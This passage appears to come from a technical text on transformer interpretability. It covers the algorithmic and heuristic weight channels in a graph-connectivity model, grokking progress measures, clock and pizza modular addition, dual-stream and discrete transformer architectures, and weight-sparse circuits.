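$$W_\ell = A_\ell\otimes I_n + B_\ell\otimes J_n$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each number in the small table with that number times the matrix on the right. The notation is a little confusing because $A$ without an index is still the adjacency matrix, while $A_\ell$ is a table of learned coefficients. Ye and colleagues call the $I$ part of the weights the algorithmic channel and the $J$ part the heuristic channel.

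Ye and colleagues prove that a layer with non-negative weights respects renumbering if and only if its weights have this form. Weights of this form respect renumbering because it leaves both $I$ and $J$ unchanged. For the converse, ReLU has no effect when nothing is negative, so the layer is a product of matrices, and any difference between the weights and their reshuffled version would change the output on some simple input. They require the symmetry for every non-negative stream, including streams that no graph could produce. This is stronger than the task requires, and a model could in principle give symmetric answers even if its individual layers violated the condition.

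A two-layer model for 24 nodes has 11,520 weights, but 40 coefficients are enough to specify a model of this form. The coefficients do not depend on $n$, so the same 40 define a model for graphs of any size. This is true of both the $I$ and $J$ parts, so deciding which of them is an algorithm requires looking at what they compute.

### What each channel computes

Write the stream before a layer as blocks $X_1, X_2, \dots$, and let $u_p$ be the column of row sums of block $X_p$. Multiplying out the attention scores gives two separate sums:

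$$hW_\ell h^{\top}=\sum_{p,q}(A_\ell)_{pq}\,X_pX_q^{\top}+\sum_{p,q}(B_\ell)_{pq}\,u_pu_q^{\top}$$

The second sum contains only row sums because $J$ adds up the entries in each row without recording which node each entry belonged to.

In the first layer the blocks are $I$ and $A$. With lower-case letters for the coefficients, the $I$ part is

$$a_{11}I+(a_{12}+a_{21})A+a_{22}A^2$$

This is zero for any two nodes more than two steps apart, and always zero for nodes in separate components. Information therefore moves only along edges. If no layer has the $J$ part, this remains true throughout the model, and the output is a weighted sum of powers of $A$, as with identity weights.

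The row sums of $I$ are all 1. Those of $A$ are the node degrees plus one, because of the self-loops. If $d_i$ is the row sum for node $i$, the $J$ part adds the following to the attention score of nodes $i$ and $k$:

$$b_{11}+b_{12}d_k+b_{21}d_i+b_{22}\,d_id_k$$

The product of the two degrees typically contributes the most, and the formula is the same whether or not a path exists. In later layers, the row sums of blocks containing higher powers of $A$ count the walks of a given length that start at a node, which generalizes the node's degree.

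The contrast is clearest for a one-layer model, whose output is exactly the sum of contributions from the two channels and the original blocks. Take identity weights again and add a $J$ part with $b_{22}=1$ and all other coefficients zero. For three pairs of nodes, none of them neighbours, the output scores are:

| Pair of nodes | Connected | From the $I$ part | From the $J$ part |
|---|---|---|---|
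| Ends of a path of four nodes | yes | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Ends of a path of five nodes | yes | 0 | 2.8 |
| a and c, where the only edges are a–b and c–d | no | 0 | 3 |

The $J$ part gives the right answer for the path of five, which is beyond a single layer's capacity, but it gives an even higher score to two nodes with no path between them. The $I$ part scores both pairs zero. No sum of the two scores with positive weights could therefore accept the connected pair and reject the other. A model trained on many connected graphs with long paths can still reduce its errors by strengthening the $J$ part, and Ye and colleagues' account of training builds on this.

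The model needs a threshold to implement the rule that nodes with many neighbours are connected, and a negative coefficient in the $J$ part can provide one. With $b_{11}=-15$ and $b_{22}=1$, for instance, the $J$ part is positive for two nodes with three neighbours each, where the product is 16, but not for two nodes with two neighbours each, where it is 9. If the coefficients are instead non-negative and the model classifies every pair with a positive score as connected, even a tiny $J$ part in the first layer makes it classify all pairs as connected, whatever their degrees. The degrees then affect only the size of the score. This still matters during training, because the loss converts a score $z$ into a probability of connection, $1-e^{-\alpha z}$ with a positive constant $\alpha$, so a higher score means a more confident answer.

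The two channels are also harder to separate in the stream than in the weights. If the first layer's $J$ part links two separate components, the blocks it appends contain that false link. The second layer's $I$ part then combines it with real edges and passes it on. Each weight matrix still splits exactly into two parts, but in a multi-layer model, not every output entry can be attributed to a single channel. The statement that the $I$ part only follows edges assumes that no earlier layer has a $J$ part.

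A further theorem shows that a $J$ part cannot be useful in an exact model. It applies to models with non-negative weights whose answers respect renumbering and whose scores are positive exactly for pairs up to $3^L$ steps apart. In such a model, a positive weight away from the diagonal of a block would link separate components in some graph, unless the weight has no effect on any graph. Ye and colleagues conclude that, apart from weights with no effect, the part of each matrix that drives attention must be a coefficient table times $I$. The theorem does not require each layer to be symmetric, so it covers some models that the stronger assumption about layers excludes.

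### Assumptions, and what training does without them

The exact results depend on a simplified model with one attention head per layer, no feed-forward blocks and no normalisation, and the proofs require non-negative weights. The two-channel form also requires every layer to respect renumbering. Ye and colleagues justify the simplification partly by citing a theorem by Nichani and colleagues that a disentangled transformer is equivalent to an ordinary transformer without feed-forward blocks. That theorem concerns a version with softmax attention and a learned output matrix. Ye and colleagues changed both, so the equivalence does not automatically carry over to their closely related model.

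Experiments support the two-channel form better than the claim that weights stay non-negative. Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 4,096 random graphs with eight nodes, starting from random weights with no restriction on their form. Its weight matrix ended up close to $A_1\otimes I_n+B_1\otimes J_n$, and models with two and three layers converged to the same form. But the colour scale of a plot of the two-layer model's first-layer weights extends well below zero, which suggests that some of these weights became negative. A weight matrix with negative entries can still be split into $I$ and $J$ parts, but ReLU can remove part of the combined score, so the contributions of the two channels no longer simply add up.

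For the three-layer model, Ye and colleagues tracked two quantities during training. The first was the distance between each weight matrix and the nearest matrix of the two-channel form, relative to the size of the weights. It became very small in all three layers. The third layer's matrix has 262,144 entries, but the two-channel form has only 128 free parameters. A random matrix would have only about 0.05% of its squared size within the form, so a close fit is very unlikely to be chance. The second quantity was the channels' energy shares, which measure how the size within the form divides between the two channels.

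The researchers also measured the symmetry itself. They renumbered the nodes of a graph, ran the model, and compared each layer's output with a renumbered copy of its original output, using a similarity measure that equals one for perfect agreement. All layers approached perfect agreement early in training.

Theory explains only part of this. In the random graphs used for training, every numbering of a graph's nodes is equally likely. Given this, Ye and colleagues prove that the average training update has the two-channel form when the weights do, so a model that has the form will keep it. But their models started from random weights without the form, and the proof does not explain why training led them to it. The evidence that training produces the form is empirical and so far comes from one family of random graphs, in which no node differs systematically from any other.

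The ordinary two-layer transformer also became almost symmetric in both layers. It had feed-forward blocks and normalisation, but Ye and colleagues kept ReLU in place of softmax. Its symmetric behaviour does not identify two channels in the weights. The weights act on 512 learned coordinates instead of on blocks with one column per node, and the theorem provides no way to divide them into channels.

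## Measuring how much each channel contributes

Splitting a connectivity model's weights into an $I$ part and a $J$ part is useful only if the two parts account for nearly all of the weights, so measurement starts with the fit. For this, one cuts a trained weight matrix $W$ into its $n \times n$ blocks and finds the nearest matrix of the two-channel form by averaging within each block. The average off-diagonal entry is the coefficient of $J$, and the average diagonal entry minus that number is the coefficient of $I$. Suppose training produced this block for three nodes:

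$$\begin{pmatrix}5.2&1.9&2.1\\2.0&4.9&2.2\\1.8&2.0&4.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The block's diagonal entries average 5 and its other entries average 2, so its nearest match is $3I+2J$. Subtracting this match from the block leaves the projection error. The size of a matrix, written $\|W\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The size of the error is 4% of the size of the block.

The symmetry score, which also works for ordinary transformers, is the similarity between a model's output $M$ for a renumbered graph and its renumbered output for the original graph:

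$$\text{score}=\text{average of }\ \frac{\langle M(PAP^{\top}),\,P\,M(A)\,P^{\top}\rangle}{\|M(PAP^{\top})\|\;\|P\,M(A)\,P^{\top}\|}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and the average runs over many graphs and renumberings. A score of 1 means the two outputs agree up to scale. Lower scores are harder to interpret, because two unrelated tables of random numbers between 0 and 1 already have a similarity of about 0.75. The score also can't distinguish an algorithm from a heuristic, because a model that follows edges, one that only multiplies degrees, and one that predicts that every pair is connected all score 1.

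If the fit is good, one can ask how the weights divide between the channels. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, the preprint of the connectivity paper, define each channel's energy share as its inner product with $W$ divided by the squared size of $W$:

$$\text{share}_I=\frac{\langle W,\,\hat A\otimes I_n\rangle}{\|W\|^2},\qquad \text{share}_J=\frac{\langle W,\,\hat B\otimes J_n\rangle}{\|W\|^2}$$

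The hats mark the fitted coefficients. The two shares add up to one minus the error's share of the squared size. In the example, the $I$ share is 45.4% and the $J$ share is 54.5%, even though the $J$ coefficient is smaller.

### What the shares depend on

For a single block $W=aI+bJ$ without any error, the shares are:

$$\text{share}_I=\frac{a^2+ab}{a^2+2ab+nb^2},\qquad \text{share}_J=\frac{ab+nb^2}{a^2+2ab+nb^2}$$

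The number of nodes appears because $I$ has $n$ non-zero entries and $J$ has $n^2$. The product $ab$ appears in both numerators because the channels overlap on the diagonal, the only place $I$ has non-zero entries and where $J$ also has ones. The last two columns of the table show a split without overlap, which assigns the whole diagonal to one part and the off-diagonal entries to the other.

| $a$ | $b$ | $n$ | $I$ share | $J$ share | Diagonal | Off-diagonal |
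|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 8 | 1.02 | −0.02 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The first two rows have the same coefficients, so they describe the same rule for graphs of different sizes, yet the $I$ share falls from 0.86 to 0.60. In the third row, the $J$ part partly cancels the diagonal, so removing it would make the matrix larger, and the $J$ share is negative. Energy shares are therefore not percentages in the usual sense. Splitting by diagonal keeps both shares between zero and one, but they still depend on $n$.

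This makes it risky to reuse one model's cut-off for another. In a single block, an $I$ share of 90% allows $b$ to be up to 7.5% of $a$ with eight nodes, but only 3.5% with 64. The share also treats all blocks alike, even though a $J$ coefficient adds the same amount to every attention score in one block and the product of two degrees in another. Shares are most useful for tracking one model of fixed size through training, which is how Ye and colleagues mainly use them.

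### A perfect score with some heuristic weight left

Ye and colleagues also compared the shares with accuracy. They divided random graphs into those whose connected pairs all lie within the model's capacity and those with at least one connected pair beyond it. They trained disentangled transformers on the two groups mixed in varying proportions and tested them on graphs made of two separate chains. The setup appears to be the one-layer model for eight nodes from their neighbouring experiments. When a small proportion of the training graphs were beyond capacity, the weights kept a $J$ part, but accuracy on the two-chain graphs stayed perfect as long as the $I$ share was above roughly 90%.

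This is hard to reconcile with the theory. With non-negative weights and a threshold at zero, even a tiny $J$ part in the first layer makes the model classify every pair as connected, so a $J$ share of 1% should already cause errors on every two-chain graph.

The preprint does not discuss this conflict. Its closest remark is that training did not force the weights to be non-negative. Allowing negative weights could be enough to resolve the conflict, as three one-layer models for eight nodes show. In each model, the $I$ part is the identity, and $b_{11}$ and $b_{22}$ are the only non-zero coefficients in the $J$ part, which adds $b_{11}+b_{22}d_id_k$ to the attention score of nodes $i$ and $k$. As before, $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ plus one. All three models find every true connection in both test graphs. The table lists how many false connections each model also finds,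 out of 16 possible.

| $J$ part | $I$ share | $J$ share | False links, two chains of four | False links, two cliques of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_{22}=0.09$ | 93% | 7% | 16 | 16 |
| $b_{11}=-0.20,\ b_{22}=0.02$ | 93% | 7% | 0 | 16 |
| $b_{11}=-0.21$ | 93% | 7% | 0 | 0 |

The model in the first row has no negative weights and fails as the theory predicts. In the second row, the $J$ part is positive only if the product $d_id_k$ exceeds 10. In two chains the product is at most 9, so ReLU sets the attention between the chains to zero. In two cliques the product is 16, and the degree heuristic takes effect. The second model would get a perfect score on two-chain graphs while containing a working heuristic.

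The $J$ part in the third row subtracts 0.21 from every attention score. Scores from the $I$ part are whole numbers, so after the subtraction those of 1 or more stay positive and ReLU sets the others to zero. The model is correct on every eight-node graph of diameter up to three, which is its full capacity, and its $J$ part is not a heuristic. The theorem that excludes a $J$ part from exact models does not apply because it assumes non-negative weights.

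Negative weights are a more likely explanation for the cut-off Ye and colleagues observed than a threshold above zero. Their definition of a correct answer puts the threshold at zero, and some of their trained weights appear to be negative. A higher threshold could still produce a similar cut-off, though at a different place. If the experiment counted a pair as connected only when its score was well above zero, a weak $J$ part would cause no errors. Suppose $b_{22}$ is positive and is the only coefficient in the $J$ part. In two chains of four, some threshold then separates the connected pairs from the unconnected ones exactly when $b_{22}$ is below 1/19, which corresponds to an $I$ share above 96%.

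Under either explanation, the 90% figure comes from one family of training runs and one kind of test graph. Reaching it does not guarantee accuracy, because models with the same share can either make no errors or produce every possible false link.

### Removing a channel and measuring the loss

A more direct way to measure a channel's contribution is to keep or remove the channel and see how well the model then performs. The best-known example predates the work on connectivity and uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a 12-hour clock, where $10+3=1$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

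The model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs early on, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low at first and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs). Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The alternative to the algorithm here is a memorised lookup of the training pairs, not a heuristic.

The algorithm uses rotation. The model represents each number by its position on a circle, as a cosine and a sine, at several frequencies $w_k=2\pi k/113$. It combines the two inputs by the usual trigonometric identities:

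$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

The attention and feed-forward blocks compute these values. The output weights then rotate back by each candidate answer $c$ and add up the results:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle but would leave almost no margin, since the highest-scoring wrong answers always score 0.998. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At $k=14$, the highest-scoring wrong answers are eight away from the right one, but at $k=35$ the same answers score −0.99. When all five cosines are added with equal weights, these answers score 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

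This formula explains 95% of the variance in the model's scores. The output weights use almost only ten directions in the feed-forward neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only those directions halved the loss, the training penalty for wrong or unsure answers, while removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

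They turned interventions of this kind into two measures that can be computed at any point in training. Both begin with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the model's scores as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.

- **Restricted loss** keeps only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It is low if the algorithm's part of the scores is good enough by itself.
- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. It is high if the model can't do without them. Nanda and colleagues compute it on the training pairs, the only ones for which a lookup has answers.

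Excluded loss relies on an assumption about the lookup. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so that removing a few leaves most of the lookup intact. The two measures, together with the ordinary losses, divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
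| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | rises | begins to fall | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the model's answers hardly change, but it gradually comes to depend on the algorithm for pairs it had memorised. Test loss drops only during cleanup, when the model removes the memorised lookup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical operations, argues that the delay occurs because the memorised solution adds noise that hides the algorithm's answers on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and so favours the solution with smaller weights. Their models did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

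Researchers can compute these measures only after they have trained the model and fully understood it, because the key frequencies are known only at the end of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual pattern for progress measures, which researchers derive from the completed mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures are specific to this task and can't predict when the sudden improvement will come.

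### Two procedures with the same frequencies

Later work found that transformers can learn a different procedure for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights that did not depend on the input. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but the model with ordinary attention used the rotation procedure, called the clock in the paper, while the other used a procedure called the pizza.

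The pizza procedure averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the model can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU provides easily, while the clock has to multiply its inputs. The two procedures give these scores at a single frequency:

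$$\text{clock: }\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes a single pizza circle unreliable for some pairs. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the procedure can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs the factor falls to 0.027. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza model to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock model. The pizza model becomes accurate by combining circles that are unreliable for different pairs.

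Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on the pizza model, one circle at a time. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the model's scores, and the pizza formula about 99%. Someone who tested only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a fair fit to a noisy network.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also introduces two measures to tell the procedures apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings. Pizza models should be symmetric because they begin by averaging the embeddings, while clock models generally are not. Distance irrelevance measures how little the score for the right answer depends on $a-b$. It is near zero when $a-b$ explains most of the variation in that score, as expected for pizza models because of their extra factor.

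| Model | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 33% | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues rule out the clock when symmetricity is high, and treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for the pizza. When they varied model width and attention strength, they found sharp transitions between the two procedures, and some models that used neither.

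Restricted loss would have missed this difference. Its filter keeps only waves in $a+b$, so it averages the pizza's extra factor over all pairs with the same sum. That average is about $2/\pi$, so a pizza model's filtered scores follow the clock formula at about 64% of its size. The restricted loss could therefore be low even though the model does not use the clock.

The clock and the pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows down the answer, and only the right answer fits all of them. Researchers who judge such a model should therefore say whether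 they are judging the abstract algorithm or the network's implementation of it.

### Choosing a measure

Energy share is the right measure of how one model's weights divide between the channels during training, provided the projection error is small. It doesn't show whether the $J$ part causes errors. To test that in the connectivity model, we can delete the $J$ part and measure the errors again, as a counterpart to restricted loss. Deletion turns all three example models with a $J$ share of 7% into the same model, with identity weights and no false links. On the two-chain graph, it removes 16 errors from the first model and none from the other two. On two cliques, it also removes 16 from the second, so the result depends on the test graph as well as the weights.

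Deleting the $I$ part is the counterpart to excluded loss. The first model then classifies every pair as connected, while the third attends to no nodes and classifies only direct neighbours as connected. This test distinguishes a $J$ part that produces answers on its own from one that only adjusts a threshold.

Neither deletion identifies the algorithm that the remaining part uses. Identifying it requires at least two candidate formulas and a quantity that differs between them, such as the dependence on $a-b$ in modular addition.

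## Architectures that keep computations apart by design

The connectivity model's layers append their outputs to the stream instead of adding them, which lets researchers measure its channels but lengthens the stream with every layer. Researchers who can train a model from scratch can also keep computations apart by restricting which blocks write to which part of the stream, which inputs a head may read, or how many weights may be nonzero. Each restriction makes part of the computation easier to understand but usually lowers performance.

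### Two streams in place of one

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, keep the usual sum but store its two parts separately, $x = x_t + x_e$. The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token embeddings, and only attention writes to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only the feed-forward blocks write to it. Without normalisation, one layer does the following:

$$x_t' = x_t + \text{Attention}(x_t + x_e,\; x_t), \qquad x_e' = x_e + \text{FeedForward}(x_t' + x_e)$$

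The first argument of Attention supplies the queries and keys, and the second supplies the values. Both streams therefore affect which positions a head attends to, but the head copies information only from the token stream. In this architecture, the toy adder's feed-forward block would write its carry to the context stream. The carry could then affect which positions later heads attend to, but those heads could not copy it to the next column.

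A second device restricts the exchange between heads. Each head owns a slice of the stream, and one of four mixing rules determines how the content of the slices may combine. With two heads of two entries each, the two intermediate rules allow matrices of these forms:

$$\text{independent: }\begin{pmatrix}a&b&0&0\\c&d&0&0\\0&0&e&f\\0&0&g&h\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Kronecker: }\begin{pmatrix}p&0&q&0\\0&p&0&q\\r&0&s&0\\0&r&0&s\end{pmatrix}$$

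Kerce and Fox trained models with 23 to 29 million weights (the paper gives both figures) on school texts in mathematics, science and reading:

| Rule | What it allows | Weights, for 8 heads of 64 entries | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | no change | 0 | – |
| Independent | any change within a head, no exchange | 32,768 | 2.50 in attention only, 2.62 throughout |
| Kronecker | adding scaled copies of whole slices | 64 | 2.48 in attention only |
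| Dense | anything | 262,144 | 2.42 |

The Kronecker rule cannot rearrange the entries within a slice, and the independent rule cannot pass anything between slices. These middle two rules therefore don't fit the hierarchy Kerce and Fox present, in which each rule can approximate everything the previous ones can do. The Kronecker model did slightly better despite having far fewer mixing weights, which may mean that exchange between heads matters more than changes within them. But the gap is only 0.02, and the paper reports a single figure for each configuration.

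The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 2.42 corresponds to a typical probability of 8.9%, one of 2.48 to 8.4%, and one of 2.62 to 7.3%. The 8% increase in loss that Kerce and Fox report, from 2.42 to 2.62, is therefore an 18% drop in probability. Their dense baseline already has two streams, and in a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. Compared with a dense single-stream model, the recommended Kronecker model therefore probably raises the loss by closer to 6% than to the 2.5% in the abstract.

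In return, a researcher can read the exchange between heads from a small table of numbers in each layer. The restrictions also seem to make heads more specialised. In the model with independent attention, one head attended most strongly to the word a pronoun refers to in 48.3% of cases, compared with about 25–30% for heads in the dense model. The heads are not fully isolated, though, because every version computes queries and keys from both entire streams, so one head's slice can change where another head attends.

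### What the two streams separate

To find out what each stream contributes, Kerce and Fox altered one stream at a time in a trained Kronecker model:

| Change | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | – |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |
| Token stream replaced with random embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% |

For the third result, the paper claims that random embeddings do more damage than zeros, but the figures it cites, "28% versus 36%", show the opposite. The results still support a weaker form of the paper's conclusion that the model needs the token stream's learned content, because random embeddings also do great damage. Zeros do even more, so part of the 36% probably comes from giving the model a vector unlike any in its training, which is the usual objection to ablation with zeros.

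The streams also overlap in what they contain. Without the token stream, the loss is 3.89, far below the 8.3 that uniform guessing among 4,000 tokens would give. The feed-forward blocks read both streams and can copy information about the tokens into the context stream, while attention brings information from the surrounding context into the token stream. The streams' names describe which kind of block wrote the information but give little indication of its content.

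The token and context streams therefore don't separate algorithmic from heuristic computation. The toy adder uses both attention and a feed-forward block, so one correct procedure would occupy both streams. The connectivity model of Ye and colleagues has no feed-forward blocks, so its algorithmic and heuristic channels would both end up in the token stream. Setting a stream to zero measures how much the model depends on one kind of block, but not whether that block runs an algorithm.

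### Sharpening the attention

Kerce and Fox propose a more direct test for algorithms. They multiply the attention scores of a trained model by a factor $\alpha$ before the softmax:

$$A_\alpha=\text{softmax}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

This is the same as raising each attention weight to the power $\alpha$ and rescaling. If a head divides its attention 60 to 40 between two positions, the larger share rises to 69% at $\alpha=2$, 84% at $\alpha=4$ and 99.8% at $\alpha=16$. A model that depends on blending several sources in the right proportions should then fail badly, while one that picks out single tokens should keep working.

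None of the models collapsed, although none had trained with sharpened attention:

| Mixing in attention | Loss at $\alpha=1$ | Loss at $\alpha=16$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Dense | 1.80 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 2.38 | 27% |

Kerce and Fox infer that the models learned "discrete algorithms". The dense model's result weakens the case for the architecture, since sharpening hurt it less than it hurt the model with independent attention. Kerce and Fox suggest that the Kronecker model did best because its heads compensate for one another's errors, but dense mixing allows at least as much communication and did worse. They did not sharpen the most restricted of the four models, which uses independent mixing throughout. The losses were not trivial either, since the typical probability of the correct token fell by 26% to 40%.

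The larger problem is that a computation can be discrete without being correct. Some of the bracket models of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues labelled unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. A head that copies only the first symbol follows a heuristic, but its choice is already discrete, so sharpening would not remove it.

An algorithm can also fail the test. In the one-layer connectivity model with identity weights, node a on the path a–b–c–d attends most to itself and gets information about d only through c. If each node could attend only to its highest-weighted node, a would copy its own row and lose the connection to d. That model uses ReLU, so one would have to impose the restriction in some other way, but its algorithm clearly depends on combining several sources.

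Sharpening doesn't guarantee that a surviving head selects anything. If a head gives every position the same weight, the weights stay equal at any $\alpha$. An average loss over ordinary text also includes many tokens that are easy to predict from the previous word, for which attention may hardly matter. Pointing the heads at random positions would be a useful comparison. Sharpening is more informative when an investigator already has a candidate procedure that copies from exactly one position at each step, because a large loss would then be evidence against that procedure.

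### Training a transformer that is already a program

Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs (2023) build discrete choices into training, whereas sharpening imposes them afterwards. Each attention head reads one named variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned table pairs each query value with a single key value, and the head copies from the closest matching position. Another kind of head counts matches. Feed-forward blocks are lookup tables, usually with two inputs. Training begins with weighted mixtures of the possible choices and gradually lowers a temperature, which concentrates each mixture on one choice. The trained model translates directly into Python.

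One such program handles sequences like b3c4a3c, where the answer is 4 because 4 followed the earlier c. The first head stores the previous token at each position, so the position of the 4 also stores c. The second head matches the final c to this stored c and copies the 4. This two-step pattern, called an induction head, also occurs in ordinary language models. The program was right on every held-out sequence.

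Its code shows how far the procedure extends. The first head looks up the previous position in a list that covers ten positions, rather than using a general rule, and the list wrongly sends position nine to position zero. The error is harmless because position nine can only hold the final letter, whose label is never used. A reader can see this from the code but could hardly guess it from the accuracy score.

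Readable code can also reveal heuristics. Friedman and colleagues examined a 300-line program that sorts short sequences with over 99% accuracy and found "a variety of heuristics". For early positions, one head checks whether the input contains a 1, and for later positions, whether it contains a 4. If there is a 1, the program raises the score for 1 in the first two places. If there is a 4, it raises the score for 4 in places three to six. Each rule is a reasonable guess about where a number usually ends up, and the program adds up the resulting scores.

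Such a sum of guesses needs a separate check to show whether it is always right. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* reports such a check on a program that counts how often each value occurs in its input. The program scored 100% on sampled sequences but output 6 when given seven copies of the number 4. Its code counted seven correctly, but no training example had required the answer 7, so the program had no label for it. Only one in 46,656 random seven-item inputs from six symbols consists of a single repeated value, so a sample can easily miss the error. Five models retrained with added examples of larger counts were right on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven items. In sorting, only one of five retrained models passed a similar check.

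Longer programs are harder to understand even when every line is clear. Two programs that rank values by frequency each had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Researchers could trace individual errors to how the programs weighted correct counts, but could not recover the full ranking procedure.

How Transformer Programs compare with ordinary transformers depends heavily on the task. On named-entity recognition, which labels the people, places and organisations in a text, the Transformer Program scored 76.1 on a standard accuracy measure and an ordinary transformer scored 70.5. On the hardest algorithmic settings, with longer inputs and more symbols, the programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to training, since a person can write a perfect program for many of these tasks within the same constraints. The later audit shows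 that making a model's choices discrete can also greatly reduce accuracy. One addition model gave completely correct answers 90.5% of the time while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from the same weights did so only 14.2% of the time.

### Extracting formulas from the Discrete Transformer

A Transformer Program can express a simple rule as a long lookup table, which makes the rule hard to see. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for formulas instead in *Weights to Code*. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable in the stream is a single number. Attention heads only copy a number from one position to another, and small two-input feed-forward networks do most of the arithmetic.

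The translation into code has three steps. The first tests whether each head copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. The second uses symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduces the outputs of each small network. The third works backwards from the answer, substituting these formulas and dropping variables with very small weights.

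In one task, the model must answer 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code copies the previous bit and combines it with the current one. With coefficients rounded to two decimal places, it amounts to

$$y_t \approx 0.01 + 0.99\,x_t + 0.99\,x_{t-1} - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1}$$

which Zhang and colleagues simplify to $x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}$. There are only four possible inputs, so anyone can confirm that the simplified formula is always right, and that the original is right after rounding.

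The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for balanced brackets, 0.67 for division by three and 0.02 for a simulation of magnetic motion. The task selection favours the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. Because each component of the architecture combines only a few numbers, a task that draws on the whole input may also need more layers as the input grows.

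The constraints also affect which algorithm the model learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the model normally computes $x_{t-1}+\text{ReLU}(x_t-x_{t-1})$. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks, it learned to copy the larger number using attention instead. Both procedures are correct, so a program extracted from a Discrete Transformer shows one way to solve the task, but an ordinary transformer may solve it differently.

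### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) keep the basic transformer design but remove most of its connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. They trained the models to predict Python code, then studied them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens.

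For each choice, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still make that choice well, with all other components fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

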